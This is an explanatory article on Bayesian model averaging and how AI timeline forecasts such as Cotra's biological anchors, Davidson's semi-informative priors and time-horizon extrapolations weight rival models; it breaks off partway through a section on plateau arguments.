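# Bayesian model averaging in AI timeline forecasts

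## What Bayesian model averaging is and what timeline forecasters take from it

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method for making predictions when several models could account for the data and nobody knows which is right. It averages the models' predictions, weighting each model by the probability, given the data, that it is the right one. Economists, meteorologists and medical statisticians use it.

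A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. The level is often transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters usually start from a model of how AI develops, and different models give dates decades apart. *Literature review of TAI timelines*, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2023, compares the best-known forecasts. The biological anchors report uses quantities in biology to estimate the computation needed to train TAI, and its median date was 2052. The semi-informative priors model leaves out such detail and is based on how long researchers have been trying and how often comparable efforts succeed. Its median was later than 2100. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who relied on their own judgement, arrived at 2043.

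A single assumption can matter as much as the choice of model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model with 33 parameters for the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than AI coding. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that one of the 33 could move AC from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether the time horizon of AI systems grows superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time humans need, that an AI completes at a given success rate. A forecaster who fixes the parameter at one value gets a much narrower forecast solely because of that choice.

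### The formula

The standard account of BMA comes from Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*. Call the models M₁ to M_K, the data D, and the outcome to be predicted Δ. The prediction is

p(Δ | D) = Σₖ p(Δ | Mₖ, D) × p(Mₖ | D)

The first factor is what model k predicts once the data have informed its parameters. The second is the model's weight, its posterior probability, which Bayes' theorem supplies:

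p(Mₖ | D) = p(D | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ) / Σₗ p(D | Mₗ) × p(Mₗ)

Here p(Mₖ) is the prior, the probability the forecaster gave the model before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood, p(D | Mₖ), is the probability of the observed data under the model, averaged over the prior distribution of the model's parameters.

Suppose two models have equal priors of 0.5, and the observed data have a probability of 0.02 under the first and 0.005 under the second. Multiplying each prior by its marginal likelihood gives 0.01 and 0.0025, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.0125, gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the chance of some event is 60% under the first model and 10% under the second, the averaged forecast is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

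The data affected this calculation only through the ratio of 0.02 to 0.005, which statisticians call the Bayes factor. Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, state the rule that posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. A forecaster who began with odds of one to four in favor of the first model would multiply them by the same factor of four, end with even weights, and forecast 35%.

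The marginal likelihood penalises needless flexibility because the probabilities a model assigns to all possible data sets must sum to one. A model that could fit almost any data set spreads its probability thinly, so it assigns little to the data actually observed. The physicist David MacKay approximated the marginal likelihood as the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values, multiplied by an "Occam factor" smaller than one. Suppose a model has one free growth rate with a uniform prior from 0 to 10, and only rates between 4 and 5 fit the data. Its Occam factor is about 1/10. A rival model that fixed the rate at 4.5 in advance has no such penalty, so the flexible model has the higher marginal likelihood only if its best-fitting rate makes the data more than ten times as probable as the rival does.

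The same arithmetic makes the weights sensitive to the width of the prior. If the prior runs from 0 to 100 instead, the Occam factor falls to about 1/100, although the fitted rate and the model's forecast hardly change. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that BMA weights are usually quite sensitive to prior assumptions, far more so than the parameter estimates within any one model, and that larger samples do not remove the sensitivity. Two analysts who use the same models, data and equal starting weights can therefore compute different final weights if they choose different parameter priors.

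### What the 1999 paper claimed

Hoeting and colleagues criticized the way practicing statisticians search for the best model and then proceed as if it had generated the data. This ignores uncertainty about which model is right, so the conclusions are overconfident. Bayesian model averaging includes that uncertainty. For example, suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a model centred on 2035 and one centred on 2055, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The variance of the mixture is the average variance within the models (25) plus the variance between their centres (100), so its standard deviation is about 11 years, more than twice that of either model alone.

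The paper also claimed that averaging predicted better than using a single model in its examples. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006), a set of lecture slides on the paper, gives the numbers. One example uses a trial of 312 patients with a chronic liver disease to find which measurements predict survival. The most probable single model held only 17% of the total weight, and a model that earlier analysts had selected held 5%. The statisticians then fitted the models on half of the data and predicted deaths in the other half. On a predictive score where lower is better, BMA had 217.1, compared with 220.7 for stepwise selection, a routine procedure for picking one model, and 221.6 for the most probable single model. In a second example, predicting body fat from 13 measurements, the best model held 14% of the weight and the top ten together held 57%.

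These gains are real but small. In a comment printed with the paper, David Draper compared the patients each method had placed in its high-risk group. In BMA's group 81% died, against 75% for stepwise selection and 72% for the most probable model, with standard errors of 5 or 6 points. He called this "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". The only clear guide he knew to when averaging helps was the number of observations per candidate predictor, since searching for a model does little harm when data are plentiful. Timeline models have many assumptions and few observations, so by Draper's rule they should gain a good deal from averaging, though scarce data also make the weights depend heavily on the priors.

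In a review of the method, Fragoso and Louzada (2015) also cite a theoretical result that BMA has a better expected logarithmic score than any single model. This score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what then happened. The expectation assumes that outcomes occur with the probabilities the weighted mixture gives them, so if the list of models is poor or the weights are wrong, the result is little guide to how well BMA will predict real outcomes.

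### The conditions, and the case where no listed model is true

Clyde and George describe the set-up behind the formula as a story in three stages. A model is drawn at random from the list according to the priors, then values are drawn for its parameters, and then the model generates the data. A model's posterior weight is the probability that it was the one drawn. On this reading, exactly one of the models is true. The models also have to predict the same thing, because Steel restricts the averaging to quantities with "a common interpretation across models". Finally, the data have to help distinguish between the models. If every model gives the observed data the same probability, the Bayes factors all equal one and the posterior weights equal the priors.

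Statisticians call the situation M-closed when the true model is on the list and M-open when it is missing. The weights don't show which situation applies, because the formula compares the listed models only with each other and the weights always sum to one. In the example above, the weights would still have been 0.8 and 0.2 if both marginal likelihoods had been a hundred times smaller, or if a model nobody had thought of gave the data a probability of 0.5.

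More data make this worse. If four more batches each favour the first model by the same factor of four, the odds reach 1,024 to 1 and its weight passes 0.999. The model gets this weight because it is the least bad of those compared, and a reader who takes 0.999 for the probability that it is true will be badly misled.

Steel accepts that economists nearly always work in the M-open case but does not think this invalidates the method. He prefers to treat a prior as a belief about which models would usefully approximate the real process, and he quotes the statistician Edward George, who argued that a mixture can approximate a process that no single model on the list captures. That defence is fair while the weights remain spread out, but once one model holds nearly all of the weight, the mixture is almost identical to that model and shares its errors. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive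 distributions* (2017) proposes stacking, one of the methods that drop the assumption of a true model and choose weights for the predictive performance of the combination.

### How timeline forecasts depart from the method

Some AI risk researchers have taken an interest in BMA. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report an emerging consensus among 22 workshop experts that the field should keep several models. They suggest averaging the results, and cite weather forecasting and epidemiology as precedents. Weather forecasters can compare each model's predictions with new outcomes every day and weight the model by its track record. Nobody can check AI risk models this way because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the catastrophes they describe have not occurred. Timeline models cannot be checked against outcomes either, because the arrival they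 forecast is a single event that has not happened yet.

Intermediate data on computing power, benchmark scores and revenue exist, but they often don't test the step on which the models disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, observes that models built on computing power assume the link between brain-equivalent computation and general AI without demonstrating it. Years of accurate predictions about the growth of computing power would not make that link more certain. Kwa wanted to test his 8-parameter model on data from before 2026 but concluded that he probably could not, because the model is about AI automating AI research, and very little of that happened before 2025.

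Forecasters mostly choose the weights themselves. In its literature review, Epoch AI gave the forecasting team Samotsvety a weight of 0.40 and the forecasting site Metaculus 0.23 among the judgement-based forecasts, and described these as "internal Epoch subjective weights". The weights reflect how much Epoch trusts each source. They cannot be probabilities that one source is true and the others false, because a team of forecasters is not a hypothesis about how the data arose.

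The AI Futures Project's 2026 timelines update comes closer to the form of BMA. It uses three methods to estimate how much effective compute (computation used in training, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need. The first extrapolates the time horizon, the second the revenue of the leading AI company, and the third "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Each author assigns weights to the methods, and the model combines the results as a weighted mixture. Coding uplift gets the most weight because the authors find it clearer what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder and expect its trend to be steadier. These are sensible reasons to trust a method, but they don't involve marginal likelihoods.

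The three methods also aren't rivals in the sense that BMA requires, because all three could be roughly right. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, treats them as separate pieces of evidence and became slightly more confident because they gave him similar dates. BMA would not add this confidence, since the average of three nearly identical distributions is about as wide as each of them. His inference requires the methods to be independent, but the same person chose the parameter values for all three, although the authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

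The models also forecast different milestones. Kwa's median of 2032 is for the automation of more than 99% of AI research and development. The AI Futures Project forecasts AC, which concerns only coding, and the biological anchors report forecasts TAI. Averaging these three dates would not give a date for any one milestone unless the forecaster first estimated the gaps between them. Some milestones are too vague for even that adjustment. When a commenter on the forum post *Broad Timelines* complained that nobody could say when half of all people had become "permanently unemployable", the reply acknowledged that such milestones are vague and could diverge, but offered no precise alternatives, saying none were available.

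### Three grades of use

Work that resembles BMA falls into three grades, depending on where the weights come from. In the first, the forecaster states priors and computes the weights from those priors and the marginal likelihoods, as in the liver study. Anyone with the same data and priors can repeat the calculation. None of the timeline forecasts described here uses weights computed this way.

With stated weights, the forecaster publishes a number for each model and uses those numbers to average the models' forecasts, as Epoch and the AI Futures Project do. The weights are judgements, but readers can correct them. If a reader thinks that 0.8 and 0.2 give the first model too much weight, they can use 0.5 and 0.5 instead, which lowers the forecast from 50% to 35%.

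Unstated weighing happens in the forecaster's head, often after a calculation with stated weights, and leaves only a final figure. One author at the AI Futures Project had a model output of 70% for AC by January 2030, thought it too confident, and lowered it to 60%, citing "unknown unknowns" and several influences that the model leaves out. The result is an all-things-considered forecast, a final judgement that adjusts the model output for what the model omits. In BMA terms, the same cut would follow from giving a weight of 0.2 to an unlisted model that puts the chance at 20%, or a weight of one seventh to a model on which AC by that date is impossible. The published 60% is consistent with both, although they are quite different beliefs about AI.

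## Listing the models and giving them starting weights

Before averaging, a forecaster has to decide which models to include and how much weight to give each one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made both decisions by judgement and wrote down her reasons. The report's median forecast was 2052.

She asked when an AI developer would be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. Her rival models address only how much computation that would take with the algorithms of 2020. Each bases its estimate on a quantity from biology, and because that quantity is also uncertain, the estimate is a probability distribution. Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

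### The six anchors

The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Her median for this anchor is much higher, about 10²⁸, partly because evolution has built a lot into a newborn's brain and partly because machines are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons. It assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, with an average brain no more powerful than a nematode worm's. Its median is about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

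Three neural network anchors start from the brain's processing speed. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the brain's rate. Going by the proportions of existing networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The computation for training is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points that training needs. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. H is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost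 at once, but one that is learning how to master complex new skills might need months of experience to get it.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. It multiplies the whole compute estimate, and she thought values from one second to several years plausible. She therefore split the range into three bands and made each an anchor. Short horizons run up to about 17 minutes, medium ones up to 12 days and long ones up to 32 years. The remaining anchor, the genome anchor, also assumes a long horizon but has far fewer parameters, one for each byte in the human genome.

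The medians below come from Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report. The summary's weights differ from Cotra's in two places.

| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight in Cotra | Weight in Epoch AI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 30% |
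| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none | 10% | 10% |

The summary swaps the short and long horizon weights. Cotra's draft states that the weights of the three anchors requiring the least compute total 35%, which is true only if the short horizon has 20%.

### Her reasons for the weights

Cotra started with the largest amount of computation, the amount evolution used, and put the probability that it would be enough at 90%. Machine learning had already made substantial progress on abilities that animals evolved, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of that computation. Training AlphaStar, a game-playing system, took about 10²³ FLOP, which by her figures is less than evolution used in one second.

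She then gave an 80% probability that the long horizon anchor, or something needing less compute, would be enough. She regarded the long horizon as the "naive default", which assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, built and trained much like existing ones, with no shortcut for learning skills that take months. It could fall short if training methods stalled or her estimates of model size and data were too low, but she saw no strong reason to expect either. She could understand someone giving one third instead of 80%, but not much less.

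Among the anchors that require less compute, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% because machine learning systems need many more examples than people do, and because companies could already afford training runs in part of its range without having produced TAI. She gave the short horizon 20% because developers might break long tasks into pieces or reward a model for quick signs of progress, and because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. She gave the genome anchor 10% because she doubted that researchers would soon find an architecture that works like a genome. She thought the medium horizon was most likely, at 30%, because the same shortcuts could plausibly reduce a horizon of months by a factor of 100 to 1,000, while reaching the short horizon would require a factor of 100,000 or more.

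These four weights add up to 65%. The long horizon got the 15% needed to bring the total to 80%, and evolution got the 10% needed to bring it to 90%. A reader who replaced the 80% with one third but kept the 90% would have to put 57% on the evolution anchor.

The weights are priors in the sense of the BMA formula, and Cotra took some care to make the anchors mutually exclusive. If the amount of computation given by one anchor is enough, any larger amount is enough too, so she asked which distribution described the minimum needed. Some of the distributions still overlap heavily (the short horizon and genome medians are only a factor of ten apart), so learning the true requirement might not reveal which anchor was right. This does not harm a forecast of dates, because two anchors that predict the same requirement also predict the same date.

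### From computation to dates

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra projected how much computation a developer could afford each year. According to Epoch AI, she expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a million-fold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these rates increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. The projection is nearly the same for every anchor, although the limit on total algorithmic gains varies. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of the weighted distribution below the amount affordable that year. This came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

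The 10% that Cotra kept for requirements above all six anchors partly addresses the problem of a true model missing from the list. She could not estimate how much more computation would be needed, so she assumed that in this case TAI would not arrive this century, which makes "none of the above" a model with a definite forecast.

The weight reserved for the possibility that none of the listed models is right has a large effect on the median. Cotra thought a reserve of 25% was defensible, but not one of 50%. Raising the reserve from 10% to 25% and shrinking the other weights in proportion multiplies every probability by 75/90, so the probability by 2050 falls from 47% to 39%. The median moves to the year in which the original forecast reached 60%, which was about 2064, twelve years later than the original median.

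The reserve also covers only the possibility that TAI is harder than every anchor implies, with no matching weight for a new method that makes the anchors irrelevant and brings TAI sooner.

### Disputes over the anchors

One commenter on the forum LessWrong thought a 5% weight was far too low for the lifetime anchor, especially since Cotra had already raised the anchor's median to allow for evolution's contribution. The commenter proposed treating 10⁴¹ FLOP as a loose upper limit and spreading 85% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between that and the training runs of the time. There are about 17 orders of magnitude in that range, so each gets 5%, and the five or so around the lifetime anchor together get 25%.

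The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 25% is the probability of a range of computation, and some of the probability Cotra gave to other anchors, such as the short horizon, also falls in that range. But the argument does show that an "even" spread depends on what one counts as a separate anchor. Dividing Cotra's 90% equally among six anchors gives the lifetime anchor 15%. If the three neural network anchors are counted as one, leaving four, the lifetime anchor gets 22.5%. Neither division is neutral, so a forecaster has to justify the list of anchors as well as the weights.

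The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method outright and expected AI sooner. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) mentions that Yudkowsky once offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Yudkowsky argued that brains and programs use computation so differently that how much one needs doesn't indicate how much the other needs. He expected researchers to reach AI by a route nobody yet knew, and guessed that models like GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He also distrusted a median thirty years away, because people had been forecasting AI in about thirty years for decades, and he thought the model had enough adjustable inputs to produce that result.

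Changing the weights could not have satisfied him, because all six anchors assume that a large enough training run would work. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that the report estimated when a brute-force route to TAI would become affordable, without assuming that TAI would come from deep learning. Anyone who found a cheaper route would get there sooner, so he read the result as a soft upper bound on the date. He also denied that the anchors led automatically to thirty years. His own median was about forty years away, and he knew people who had read the same analysis and settled on fifteen or fewer.

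Karnofsky's reply defends the report well but creates a problem for its median, because a weighted average of upper bounds is itself an upper bound. Cotra nevertheless treated the output as a rough central estimate. She expected it to be too early in the near term, because data or regulation might hold TAI back, and too late in the long term, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build it.

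So far, Yudkowsky has been more accurate about the dates and Cotra about the method. As Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) points out, no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and larger training runs have kept producing better models, but a median in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

### The 2022 update

In 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important change was to what she counted as transformative. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought a model that could automate most machine learning research would be enough, because AI could then speed up its own development and soon automate the rest of science. A model for that narrower job could be smaller and would probably need only short training horizons.

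This favoured the anchors on her list that required the least compute, and she also added another low-compute anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon was about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for the old short horizon anchor. She had thought of this possibility in 2020 but had not modelled it separately.

Other changes affected every anchor. Cotra found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. If computation grows 2.5-fold a year, that correction alone makes every anchor's date about two and a half years earlier. She also expected more investment, and help from AI itself, to speed up progress in hardware and algorithms.

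She summarized the change in her 2036 forecast as a likelihood ratio, in effect a Bayes factor, of about three, dividing her new odds (0.35/0.65) by her old ones (0.15/0.85). The ratio measures how much she changed her forecast but can't show that the evidence justified the change.

### Whether the weights mattered

According to Alexander, deleting every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the forecast. This is because Cotra put 35% of the weight on the three anchors that require less compute and another 35% on the long horizon, evolution and the reserve combined, so the middle of the whole distribution is close to the middle of the medium horizon anchor. Alexander is unsure whether the averaging worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

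The same check works for the disputed weights. Epoch AI's reversed figures raise the average of the anchors by less than a third of an order of magnitude, which is under a year of growth at 2.5-fold per year. Giving the lifetime anchor 25% and shrinking the others in proportion lowers the average by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly four years. This changes the early part of the forecast much more, because the lifetime anchor supplies much of the probability before 2030 and its contribution would be five times as large. The weights therefore matter more for estimating the chance of TAI within ten years than for estimating the median.

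Alexander attributes most of the error to the growth of effective compute. He puts the forecast at 3.6-fold growth a year. This is higher than the 2.5-fold above, probably because Cotra expected spending to rise faster before 2025. Actual growth was about 10.7-fold a year, the product of 3.6-fold growth in computation and 3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency.

Cotra's estimates of spending and prices had been close, but she had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for TAI, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a task that no system can yet do. Later research suggested that gains are instead faster at the frontier,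 where the easy improvements are not yet used up. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

Starting from the 10²³ FLOP of GPT-3, steady growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches the lifetime median in 9 years, the medium horizon median in 21 and the evolution median in 32. At 10.7-fold a year, the waits are 5, 11 and 17 years. Every wait shrinks by about 46%, so the average does too, whatever weights a forecaster uses. Averaging reduces the effect of a mistake in one anchor, but not of a mistake in an assumption they all share, such as the growth rate. Cotra's medians spanned thirteen orders of magnitude, yet the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast at the time Alexander wrote.

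Alexander's account makes growth look more decisive than it was. He cites John Crox's 2025 recalculation, which used Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model and arrived at about 2030. Faster growth alone moved Crox's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to 2034. With growth unchanged, lowering the required computation by almost four orders of magnitude moved the date from 2040 to 2032. Crox based that reduction on how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. The anchors were meant to estimate this required computation. Low and high anchors cancelled out around the centre Cotra had chosen, but this could not show that the centre was right.

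A forecaster can hedge a shared input by giving it a distribution. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for using single values for algorithmic progress and falling prices, which he thought made it overconfident. With equal weights on 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth, for example, the medium horizon anchor would have given 2041 and 2031 equal probability.

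The right range for algorithmic progress is still disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between three-fold and four-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports 16-fold to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025. That measure tracks how little compute later models need to match the ability of earlier ones, so it may overstate progress at the frontier. Even so, a forecaster who fixed the rate at three-fold would be repeating Cotra's mistake.

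## Revising the weights as evidence arrives

When Cotra updated her forecast in 2022, she judged for herself how much the new evidence mattered. Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, had already published a model that calculates the revision, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He used very little evidence: AI research began in 1956 and had not produced AGI by the end of 2020.

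### Sixty-four failed trials

Davidson treated research as a series of trials, for example one per calendar year, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, f, and lowers the estimate after each failure. With Davidson's usual setting for how quickly failures count, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1 / (1/f + n)

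If f is 1/100, the chance starts at 1% and falls to 0.5% after 100 failures. Davidson calls each choice of inputs an update rule. Multiplying the chances of failure in successive years gives the probability of the whole run of failures under a rule. For f = 1/10 the product is 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 and so on up to 72/73. Almost everything cancels, leaving 9/73. In general,

P(n failures) = (1/f − 1) / (1/f + n − 1)

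This is the rule's marginal likelihood, so a forecaster who is unsure about f can give several rules equal weights and let Bayes' theorem revise them:

| First-trial probability | Starting weight | Probability of 64 failures | Weight after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 61% | 36% | 9% |
| 1/1000 | 33% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

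The average chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5% with equal weights and 5.4% with the revised weights. Davidson reports the same figures and argues that anyone who averages several rules has to revise the weights, because fixed weights lead to inconsistent predictions. Revising the weights this way is very close to strict BMA. The priors are judgements, but the rest follows from them and the data.

The evidence is weak, however. Decades of failure count against rules that made early AGI likely, but they barely change the relative weights of the pessimistic ones. If the candidates are 1/1000 and 1/10,000, equal weights become 49% and 51%. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought it extremely difficult from the start.

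The result also depends on when the trials began. Davidson considered a start in 2000, roughly when computers as powerful as the brain became affordable. That leaves only 20 failures, so the three weights become 15%, 39% and 46%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 doubles to about 11%.

Davidson also allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, in which case failure was certain. If this hypothesis starts with 20% of the weight and the alternative is a rule with f = 1/10, it ends with 67%. He found such a large change implausible and took this as a reason to prefer values of f below 1/20. This is a sensible check, but it means he chose the priors partly by looking at how the data would change them.

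His central estimate was 8% by 2036. He reached it by giving 30% of the starting weight to each of three ways of defining a trial (by calendar years, researchers' working years or computing power) and 10% to impossibility. Other inputs he found reasonable produced estimates from 1% to 18%.

The model's main limitation is that it leaves out evidence of progress short of AGI. Davidson calculated in advance that his 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Between 2020 and 2025, language models went from GPT-3 to systems that can complete software tasks lasting hours, but the model counts those years only as five more failures to develop AGI. Davidson knew this and offered his result as a prior, to be updated on evidence about how close AGI is.

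### Three shapes for one trend

Forecasters now use the growth of time horizons more than any other evidence, but they disagree about the shape of the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) weighted three shapes in *Timelines Forecast*, the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland put 45% on exponential growth, 45% on superexponential growth and 10% on subexponential growth, while Jurkovic put 50%, 40% and 10% on the same shapes. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before in the superexponential case, and 10% more in the subexponential case.

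Lifland's central inputs show how much the forecast depends on the growth curve. He started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 doublings. Exponential growth gets there in 73 months, in spring 2031, while slower-than-exponential growth takes 14 years. Superexponential growth takes 37 months and reaches an infinite horizon after 45, because the doubling times shrink towards zero. The full forecast also adjusts for factors such as cost and AI's own help with research.

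The two forecasters gave two reasons to take superexponential growth seriously. Horizons had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months over the whole period from 2019, though there were few data points. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and that the same might be true for AI. They did not calculate how well each growth curve fitted the data.

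*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, treats each AI as a student with an ability score and each task as an exam question. Longer tasks are harder on average, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It then fits four curves to the growth of ability over time. One gives exponential growth in time horizons, a quadratic curve gives superexponential growth, a power law can give either, and a saturating curve levels off.

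| Curve | Mean date, one-month horizon | Mean date, 125-year horizon | 95% interval, 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never reached | Almost never reached | None |

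The four curves fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differ by at most about six points on a logarithmic scale, which the reanalysis treats as a tie. The reanalysis also includes a curve on which horizons become infinite at a definite date, but the data did not change the prior probabilities for that date. The only shape that fit poorly was slower-than-exponential growth without a ceiling, which the power law allowed.

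### Weighting by predictive accuracy

A forecaster could still use the small differences in fit to set weights by stacking. This method leaves out each observation in turn, has every model predict it from the rest, and chooses the weights that would have made the combined predictions most accurate. In symbols, it chooses weights wₖ that add up to one and maximise

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ × p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where yᵢ is the observation left out and y₋ᵢ is all the others.

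A coin example shows how stacking differs from BMA. Suppose one model gives heads a probability of 80%, another gives it 20%, and 51 of 100 tosses land heads. Both models are wrong, but the Bayes factor favors the first by 4⁵¹/4⁴⁹, or 16, so BMA with equal priors gives that model 94% of the weight and forecasts heads with a probability of 76%. Stacking gives the first model 52% of the weight and forecasts heads with a probability of 51%.

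A data science student who followed up the reanalysis used stacking to compare a steady exponential trend with one that bends once. The best-fitting bend was in early 2024, and the bent trend got 64% of the weight. The student called this a lean toward the bent trend, because the two trends fit almost equally well. As in the coin example, a stacking weight is a share in a mixture, so the 64% is not the probability that the trend bent.

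A bend matters because it explains the recent speed-up without continuing acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of spending on computation. On a superexponential curve, growth would instead keep accelerating. Stacking helps little in choosing between these futures because it rewards accuracy on held-out results from the same years as the rest of the data, while the forecasts concern horizons thousands of times longer.

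### The dispute over superexponential growth

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it unreasonable to give a superexponential fit to METR's measurements a weight of more than about 5%. He has also rejected the argument that people have "meta-skills" for carrying out projects of any length, and that an AI that acquired them would find each further doubling in project length easier. He accepts that AI could speed up its own development, and his objection concerns superexponential growth without that effect.

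The forecasters largely conceded the point about the data, replying that the measurements barely distinguish the two shapes and that they based their weight on conceptual arguments, chiefly the one about meta-skills. They rely less on the argument that an AI better than people at everything should have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. This is because METR grades AI on its absolute success rate, so even a superhuman system might fail too many very long tasks.

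In BMA terms, both sides accept a Bayes factor close to one and disagree about the prior. Raising the weight from 5% to 45% would take a Bayes factor of about 16, and nobody has produced evidence that strong. Hilton is right that the fit can't justify a high weight, but it can't justify a low one either, so his 5% also needs an argument about how AI learns long tasks.

If the average included only the exponential and quadratic curves in the table, raising the quadratic's weight from 5% to 45% would make the mean date for a 125-year horizon about a year earlier. In the AI Futures Project's later model, however, the parameter for superexponential growth can shift the forecast date of the Automated Coder by about two decades.

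Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate that parameter, so his model doesn't use time horizons. In his model, effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year, and the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do the rest, and their work limits the speed of research, so research goes twice as fast when half the work is automated. Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and half of the work in January 2026.

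The model rules out superexponential growth in capability unless its inputs grow superexponentially, which in effect gives that hypothesis a weight of zero. Kwa did this to be conservative, and his median was still 2032. But some of the uncertainty reappears in the steepness of the S-curve. Across his range of values, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between a thousandfold and a 240-millionfold increase in effective compute. That would take about 3 to 8 years at the initial growth rate, not counting any speedup from AI. Studies of how much AI helps researchers could narrow this range, which is an advantage over a parameter that depends on tasks lasting months or years.

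### The case for a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau just as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models and put its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at June 6, 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

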